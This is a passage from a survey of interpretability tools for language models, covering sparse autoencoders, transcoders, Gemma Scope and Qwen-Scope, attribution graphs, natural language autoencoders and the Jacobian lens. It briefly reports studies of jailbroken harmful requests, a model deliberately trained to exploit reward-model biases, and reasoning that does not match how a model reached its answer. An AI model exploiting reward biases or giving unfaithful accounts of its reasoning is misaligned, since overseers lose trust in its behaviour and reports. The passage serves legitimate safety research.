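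Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a single safety task, which contributed to its decision to give SAE research lower priority. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their experiments on detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

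The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what DeepMind had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x scored 0.002 lower in AUROC on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. With the chat-trained SAEs, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of latents for it. The dictionary may also represent misleading patterns in the training prompts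 just as cleanly as the relevant ones.

### Whether better SAEs close the gap

Most of these tests used SAEs from 2024, and newer designs might do better. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia 160M, and scored them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight at the usual sparsity levels, though they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other designs.

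One of those measures starts with a classifier that is meant to predict people's professions but has also learned to rely on their gender. Deleting the latents for gender should make its predictions more accurate. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs did worse on this measure, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The other designs probably got worse because wider dictionaries split gender among more latents.

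SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so a high score doesn't mean that an SAE beats a simpler method. Karvonen and colleagues say that baselines did better on several tasks. SAEs clearly won one comparison, in which a classifier could use either a single latent or a single number from the residual stream. That is a weak baseline, since there is no reason to expect a concept to be stored in one of those numbers, and a linear probe would use all of them.

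Kantamneni and colleagues also tried eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024 on their own datasets. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### What Alibaba did with Qwen-Scope

The preprint *Qwen-Scope* presents the suite as tools for developing models, with examples in steering, benchmark analysis, work on training data, and further training. The comparisons vary widely in strength.

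| Task | Result with SAEs | What the Qwen team compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | two successful examples | nothing |
| Finding redundant benchmarks | rank correlation of about 0.85 with the measured redundancy | no other way of predicting it |
| Detecting toxic text | F1 above 0.90 in English | no probe or trained classifier |
| Writing safety training data | 77.75% accuracy | 72.00% with untargeted synthetic data |
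| Reducing unwanted Chinese in Qwen3 1.7B | 0.22% of answers | 0.81% with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.66% with added reinforcement learning, 0.53% with an added penalty |
| Reducing endless repetition | much less repetition in three models | ordinary reinforcement learning |

In one steering example, Qwen3 had switched to Chinese while answering in English, and turning down a Chinese-language latent fixed the answer. In the other, steering with a different latent made the model continue a modern story in classical Chinese style. A prompt might have had the same effect in either case, but the team didn't try one.

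The benchmark analysis records which latents each test question activates. If a small sample of questions activates most of the latents that the whole benchmark does, the rest probably add little. The team checked this on 17 benchmarks by measuring how few questions were enough to rank 26 partly trained models correctly. Redundancy tends to rise with the number of questions on both measures, so a benchmark's length might predict much of the result without an SAE. SuperGPQA is one exception, with 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy. The same method found that 63% of the latents for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also appeared for the harder MATH benchmark, but only 10% of the latents for MATH appeared for GSM8K.

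For toxicity, the team selected latents that fired more often on toxic texts, then flagged any new text that made at least one of them fire. This doesn't require training a classifier, but it does require labels. The team used 4,000 labeled texts for each of 13 languages, though a tenth of them gave about 99% of the performance. A linear probe could have used the same labels. Latents selected on English text also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

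The safety data experiment has a fairer comparison. The team looked for safety-related latents that existing training examples never activated, had a language model write new examples from those latents' labels, and kept those that activated the latents. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples. The model reached 77.75% accuracy, compared with 71.75% when trained on 8,000 real examples and 78.75% when trained on 120,000.

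The higher accuracy came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. The share of harmless requests refused fell to 20.5%, from 36.0% with untargeted synthetic data, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20.0% to 24.0%. The experiment does not show whether a language model could have found the missing topics by reading the existing examples.

The strongest test was on language mixing. During fine-tuning, the SAE method added a penalty whenever the latents for an unwanted language rose above their usual level on text in other languages. It clearly beat both alternatives on Qwen3 1.7B. On Qwen3 8B, its advantage for Chinese was small, with language mixing in 0.66% of answers compared with 0.70% for each alternative. With a smaller training set, reinforcement learning reduced unwanted Russian slightly more than the SAE method.

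Models rarely produce endlessly repetitive answers during ordinary reinforcement learning, so they seldom get the chance to learn to avoid them. To reduce such repetition, the team turned up the repetition latents for one answer in each group of practice answers, making the model repeat itself. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary training in all three Qwen3 models. The team didn't test whether pasting the same sentence repeatedly into a practice answer would have worked as well.

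An earlier attempt to steer the model towards better answers failed. Steering couldn't make it reason correctly through several steps, and sometimes made its writing less fluent. Lower fluency doesn't matter in an answer the model is meant to avoid.

### Concepts nobody has named

To train a linear probe for harmful intent, someone must first think of that concept and collect examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this explains SAEs' mixed record. They say SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones.

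While preparing data for DeepMind's experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best SAE latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the SAEs helped clean the data even though the linear probe then outperformed them.

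Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. Using a latent for punctuation, they noticed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for bad grammar did not match many of the labels. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

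But logistic regression, the standard linear probe, could find both problems too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their human-versus-AI probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. In CoLA, the sentences where the probe disagreed with the labels were mostly ungrammatical. So a probe can reveal a concept nobody had named, if someone has already sorted the texts into two groups.

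SAEs still have two advantages over probes here. A probe gives one direction for the whole difference between the groups, while an SAE can split it into several differences, each with its own latent. People can also search an SAE's labelled latents when they have no groups to compare.

Measuring how well SAEs discover concepts is harder, because nobody has a list of the concepts they should find. Artificial data avoids this problem because its true features are known, but results vary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The SAE that Claude improved overnight did far better on a different artificial dataset. If real dictionaries recover anywhere near 7% to 9% of a model's features, a surprising latent can still be a useful lead, but not finding one is only weak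 evidence that the model lacks the feature.

### Useful tools and correct explanations

DeepMind's linear probe for harmful requests was almost perfect, but it shows only that a weighted sum can read the information from Gemma 2's activations. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request. Prompting was the best way to steer, though it reveals even less about a model's internals.

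An SAE can therefore perform worse than these methods and still describe part of the model correctly. DeepMind's result is evidence against the claim that a few latents in those SAEs contain what the model represents about harmful intent, but it doesn't show that the latent for question marks was wrong. None of the four comparative studies tested transcoders, which can trace a computation through the layers in a way that a single probe or prompt can't.

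Practical success is also weaker evidence than it seems unless researchers check why the method worked. The Qwen team partly checked this for language mixing. The Chinese latent's score rose over several tokens before the model switched to Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect. These results would be useful evidence about the cause even if another training method had reduced the mixing just as well.

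The check suggested that the repetition latents represent repetition of any kind, not just the "endless repetition" in the team's first explanation. Turning them up made Qwen3 repeat itself and turning them down made it stop, but they were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied out the choices in a multiple-choice test. The training method worked even though the first explanation was wrong.

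## Does a public suite mark understanding or only make it possible?

A public suite makes understanding possible, but the findings come later and cover only small parts of the model. About four months after DeepMind released Gemma Scope, researchers used it to explain part of why Gemma 2 declines some questions. Ten months after the release, it became possible to trace the model's computations on a public website. DeepMind's second suite came with a list of 22 open problems, 18 of which had also been on the 2024 list. Suites are also no longer the only starting point. One tool from 2026 covered 36 open-weight models within four days of its release.

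### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

A chat model asked about an obscure person may respond that it has no information, or it may invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to look for latents that influence which response it gives.

They asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then checked which latents fired on the last token of each name and gave every latent a score:

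separation score = share of unknown names on which it fires − share of known names on which it fires

A latent that fires on 80% of the unknown players and 10% of the known ones scores 0.7 for players, the difference between the two rates. Such a latent might respond only to something about players' names, so Ferrando and colleagues took each latent's lowest score across the four kinds of name and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest. In Gemma 2 2B, that latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". A matching latent for known names fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The best latents were in the middle layers.

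Next, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction to its activations, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, which could disrupt a model in many ways. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

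They also found part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads in Gemma 2 retrieve facts from the last token of a name, and the unknown-name direction reduces their attention to that token. This links recognising a name to answering a question about it, but doesn't explain how the earlier layers detect that a name is unfamiliar.

The paper appeared in November 2024, between 93 and 122 days after Gemma Scope. But Ferrando and Obeso had a head start. Lieberum and colleagues thank them for testing the suite before its release. Two of the suite's makers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the paper. A team that first saw the files on release day would probably have needed longer.

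### Tracing "Dallas" to "Austin"

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* includes an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The graph uses Gemma Scope's transcoders, which have about 16,000 latents in each layer. It shows which latents contributed to "Austin" and how strongly each contributed to the others.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes how the software builds one. It replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term for whatever the transcoder missed on this prompt, so the model's output stays the same. It also freezes the attention patterns, so that the direct effect of one latent on another becomes a single number. It then works backwards from the predicted token to the latents that raised its score, to the latents that activated those, and finally to the words of the prompt.

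In simplified form, the Dallas graph has two routes. The word "Dallas" activates latents for Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and the word "capital" activates latents for naming a capital city. Both groups of latents raise the score of "Austin". So the model seems to work in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The tutorial for the circuit-tracer software tests this by replacing the Texas latents with latents for California, which changes the answer to "Sacramento".

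*Cross-Layer TopK* describes two scores that measure how much a graph leaves unexplained. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error term, with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the prediction. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt to the prediction that never passes through an error term. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from latents or words and 20% from errors. The completeness score is then 0.8 however long the graph is, but the replacement score falls as paths get longer, because only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence avoids errors across two nodes and only 41% across four. Long chains of reasoning are harder to explain than short ones, even with the same transcoders.

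A higher replacement score doesn't always mean better transcoders. In a comparison of four designs on 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that JumpReLU transcoders had the second-highest score despite having the worst reconstruction error. Their 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring design, gave influence more paths around the errors.

Neither score counts the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. The Dallas graph also covers only one sentence. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders they had trained themselves, and found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

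Computing an attribution graph takes seconds for Qwen3 0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen3 14B. Reading one takes longer, because someone has to notice, for example, that a dozen latents all relate to Texas and group them under one label. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of this grouping.

Lin (2025) announced the public tool in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* on 13 June 2025, 317 days after Gemma Scope. Most of that wait was for the method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) published on 27 March, 239 days after Gemma Scope. With the software in place, Neuronpedia could draw graphs for Gemma 3 by 28 January 2026, 40 days after Gemma Scope 2.

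*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) lists graphs for Qwen3 4B as a new feature of the tool on 6 August 2025, so that model's transcoders existed within about 100 days of its release. A later post had suggested an upper limit of 200 days.

### Agent memory in Gemma 3

Some AI agents keep notes between tasks by writing facts to a store, reading them back and managing what is already there. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for the latents behind these operations, first in Qwen3 models and then, using Gemma Scope 2's transcoders, in the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B. For each operation, the study selected up to ten latents and compared the effect of removing them with that of removing random latents from the same layers.

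In the 1B model, the difference was 0.27 for managing memory but only 0.06 for writing and 0.05 for reading. In the 4B model, it rose to 0.29 for writing and 0.33 for reading. Writing and reading also shared more latents, and a hub appeared at layer 31, near the top of the network. In the Qwen3 models, too, latents for managing memory were detectable at a smaller model size than those for writing and reading.

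This comparison needed transcoders for every layer of chat models in at least two sizes. The first Gemma Scope had a full set for only one model, which was a base model. Still, finding ten important latents is far from explaining why the model writes down what it does.

Other researchers have studied the new suite itself. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether a latent's label still fits when a text's language, script or wording changes. The study used SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 27B and found the same overall pattern in the 1B and 12B models. It also found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B using Llama Scope, a suite released more than a year and a half earlier.

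The table compares the two waits. Where only the month of publication is certain, it gives a range.

| Result | From the model's release to the suite | From the suite to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 | 0 days (2B), 34 days (9B) | 93 to 122 days |
| Public graphs for Gemma 2 2B | 0 days | at most 317 days |
| Public graphs for Gemma 3 | 282 days | at most 40 days |
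| Latents for agent memory in Gemma 3 | 282 days | 133 to 163 days |
| Study of labels in Gemma 3 | 282 days | 164 to 193 days |

The wait from suite to results was longer than the wait from model to suite for Gemma 2, but shorter for Gemma 3. These results may not be the first from each suite, so the wait for results could be shorter than the table suggests. But the two research papers on Gemma 3 took about as long after the suite as Ferrando and colleagues' paper did after the Gemma 2 suite, or somewhat longer, even though the Gemma 3 suite was much larger and the software had improved.

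### The questions that stayed open

Both Gemma Scope papers end with a list of open problems that the tools might help solve. The 2024 list, which Nanda wrote, has 25 problems, and the 2025 list has 22. Eighteen appear on both, if reworded or extended questions count as the same.

One of these questions is how a model adds numbers. Lieberum and colleagues asked this about Gemma 2 2B in 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic gave a detailed answer for Claude 3.5 Haiku, without using a public suite. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the sum along one route and works out along another that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. The 2025 list includes the question of whether Gemma 3 4B uses a similar method, which still seems to be open.

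Chain of thought is also on both lists. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took 100 latents from the middle of Gemma 2 2B that fired more on written reasoning than on other text. The study inserted words typical of reasoning into ordinary text to test whether the latents only detect those words. Depending on the dataset, 44 or 57 of the latents did not respond to the words alone. The study examined 40 of these with the help of a language model and found no genuine reasoning latent among them. Most responded to things like formal sentence structure or phrases that introduce a step.

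That is a useful warning about labels such as "reasoning", but it covers only one layer of a small model from 2024. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues made the question harder by also asking what changes when a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base model, but the same latents controlled refusals in the chat model, so fine-tuning had apparently put an existing mechanism to a new use. This partly answers the question of what fine-tuning does inside a model, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also studies, using Gemma Scope 2.

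Other recurring questions have answers, though perhaps not the ones the suites' makers hoped for. Latents steered worse than prompts and detected harmful requests less reliably than linear probes. Engels and colleagues measured how much of an SAE's error a linear function can't predict, but didn't establish what the unpredicted part contains.

Seven questions disappeared from the list, including whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model. Nobody has answered yes, and the experiments with different seeds suggest that no single list of latents is the right one. All three questions about improving SAEs disappeared too, as McDougall and colleagues had become more interested in tracing large circuits and explaining strange behaviour.

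If releasing a suite were the same as understanding the model, the makers of the first suite would have had fewer questions left to repeat. The repetition doesn't prove that the field stood still, though, because some questions were asked again about a larger model and others may take longer than 16 months to answer.

### Three views of what a suite is worth

DeepMind has mostly treated its suites as shared infrastructure. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs an immature technique and released theirs so that others could do more ambitious work. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who work at Anthropic, DeepMind and Goodfire, compare understanding AI models to biology because nobody deliberately programmed the mechanisms in either. On this view, a suite is like a new microscope, and its release date matters because of what people go on to discover with it.

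A more generous view is that a good dictionary is already partial understanding. Bricken and colleagues came close to this view in 2023, when they presented SAEs as a way to break a network into parts that are easier to interpret than neurons. Someone who learns that Gemma 2 has a latent for unfamiliar names knows something new about the model. But most latents in a new suite have no label, and labels are often wrong. Even an accurate list of parts doesn't explain how they work together. The Dallas graph needed transcoders, a tracing method and an intervention as well as labels for the latents.

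Others think that a complete account of a model is the wrong goal. In March 2025, DeepMind said it was giving SAE research lower priority because its SAEs had performed worse than linear probes. It kept SAEs as one tool among several and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. McDougall and colleagues say they built it in response to a surge of work using SAEs.

In the December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, and his colleagues argue that progress towards full reverse engineering has been disappointing. They recommend starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on tasks with checkable results, and trying the simplest method first, whether that is a prompt, a probe or an SAE. In an earlier essay, Nanda argued that interpretability is unlikely to prove that a model isn't deceptive,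 because researchers can't be sure they haven't missed something. He still thinks it's worth having as one safeguard among several.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on TopK SAEs, replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the attempt to understand networks fully is making steady progress and is worth continuing, because a real explanation should hold even in untested situations. His main evidence is a set of small transformers that OpenAI trained with most weights fixed at zero. Their circuits are much smaller than those in ordinary models, and for a task such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, people can follow nearly every step the model takes.

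Gao's examples rebut the complaint that researchers never reach full explanations, at least for simple tasks. They don't yet help with Gemma or Llama, because OpenAI had to train new models from scratch, which took much more compute to reach the same ability. A pragmatic researcher can reply that the models people use need checking now, and that an incomplete tool is better for that job than a complete explanation of a different model.

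The two camps would date understanding differently, but neither would date it from a suite's release. For Nanda, the important date is when a tool helps to solve a practical problem, and for Gao it's when an explanation accounts for nearly everything the model does on a task.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool that describes activations in sentences. The tool, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone.

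An SAE must represent each activation with a few latents, while a natural language autoencoder must do so in a few hundred words. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can closely approximate the original activation. This reward doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and some early runs turned into gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary writing.

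The summaries alone are enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%. For Gemma 3 27B, it took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs to get from 38% to 71%. That is

16 × 36 hours = 576 GPU-hours

for one layer, before counting the work on summaries. Covering all 62 layers in the same way would take about 36,000 GPU-hours, roughly the estimate for the whole of Gemma Scope.

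Using the tool also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so running it on every token of a 10,000-token conversation would generate about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for much longer conversations.

The verbaliser's sentences can suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The sentences mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

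The texts also contain false statements. For a passage about a dynasty, the description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust details less than themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. A deeper problem is that the verbaliser is a language model, so it might infer things the activation doesn't contain. An SAE latent, by contrast, is a simple function of the activation, so people can check exactly why it fired.

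In one test, AI agents had to work out why a model behaved oddly. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this cause without the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The choice of layer mattered, though, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't reveal the idea either.

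According to Lin and Chanin, Neuronpedia's first natural language autoencoders were for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic published the method 421 days after Gemma 3 27B's release and 517 days after Llama 3.3 70B's, both longer than the wait for Gemma Scope 2. Lin and Chanin also had the Gemma verbaliser describe SAE latents, and some of the descriptions were passable. If further tests confirm this, the verbaliser could become a cheaper way to label a suite.

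### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, on 6 July, Anthropic released the Jacobian lens in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). This tool takes much less compute. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains the method. Suppose someone nudges the activation h at one layer and position. The nudge changes the activations in the final layer, at that position and at later ones. For small nudges, a matrix called the Jacobian gives the size of each change. The researchers average this matrix over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer. They then score every word in the vocabulary with

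scores = W (J h)

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into word scores. (The full version also rescales J h first.) Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to mention a concept.

Suppose h = (3, 1), the layers between h and the final layer swap its two numbers, and the final layer reads "cat" along (1, 0) and "spider" along (0, 1). Then J h = (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens correctly puts "spider" first. The logit lens, an older method, applies W directly to h, so it scores "cat" at 3 and "spider" at 1.

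Researchers can therefore use the lens to look for intermediate steps that a model doesn't write down. In an example from Neuronpedia, a Qwen model correctly answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It doesn't write out any reasoning, but "spiders" is at the top of the lens's list. The paper also reports that when researchers suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with harder reasoning.

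A lens has no sparsity setting or dictionary width, so there is little to tune. For Gemma 2 9B, J would have about 13 million entries per layer (3,584 × 3,584) and about 540 million across all 42 layers, compared with about 940 million parameters in a single SAE with 131,072 latents. Computing J exactly takes 3,584 backward passes per prompt, one for each of the model's dimensions. Fewer prompts may be enough, since the paper's main results held when the number of prompts varied. One replication fitted a lens to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, the large model that Qwen-Scope leaves out, from only four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

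By 10 July, four days after the announcement, Neuronpedia had lenses for 36 models. The largest was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Neuronpedia asked for help with larger ones. Individuals have since added lenses for newer models. *jspace lenses* has lenses for five models, including the chat versions of Gemma 4 E4B and 12B. The E4B lens was fitted on 100 prompts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has lenses for eight models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and refers to a separate set for DeepSeek.

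The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, though the paper describes extensions for longer phrases. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. It may also work badly on some models, so even a lens that takes an hour to fit needs testing before anyone relies on it. In one attempt on GPT-2, the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

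### What the suite's date still measures

Before 2026, outsiders usually couldn't look for named concepts at every layer of a model until a suite for it was released. A suite's release date is now a weaker guide to when this becomes possible, because the Jacobian lens offers another way to do it. As of late November, Neuronpedia listed no SAEs or transcoders for Qwen3.6 27B, although people could already download a Jacobian lens for it.

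SAEs still have an advantage for concepts that take more than one word to name. For "a person the model doesn't recognise", a lens might show "unknown" or nothing at all. SAEs also come with a checkable rule for when each latent fires, which a natural language autoencoder lacks. An SAE suite therefore still gives researchers something new, but its release date no longer marks when they could first examine the model's internals.

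The release date of the first full set of transcoders has lost less of its significance. On the Dallas prompt, a Jacobian lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers, and a natural language autoencoder might describe a question about a Texan city. Neither would show which parts of which MLPs turned "Dallas" into "Texas". Researchers need transcoders, or something like them, to trace that step, and Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 still seem to have no public transcoder set.
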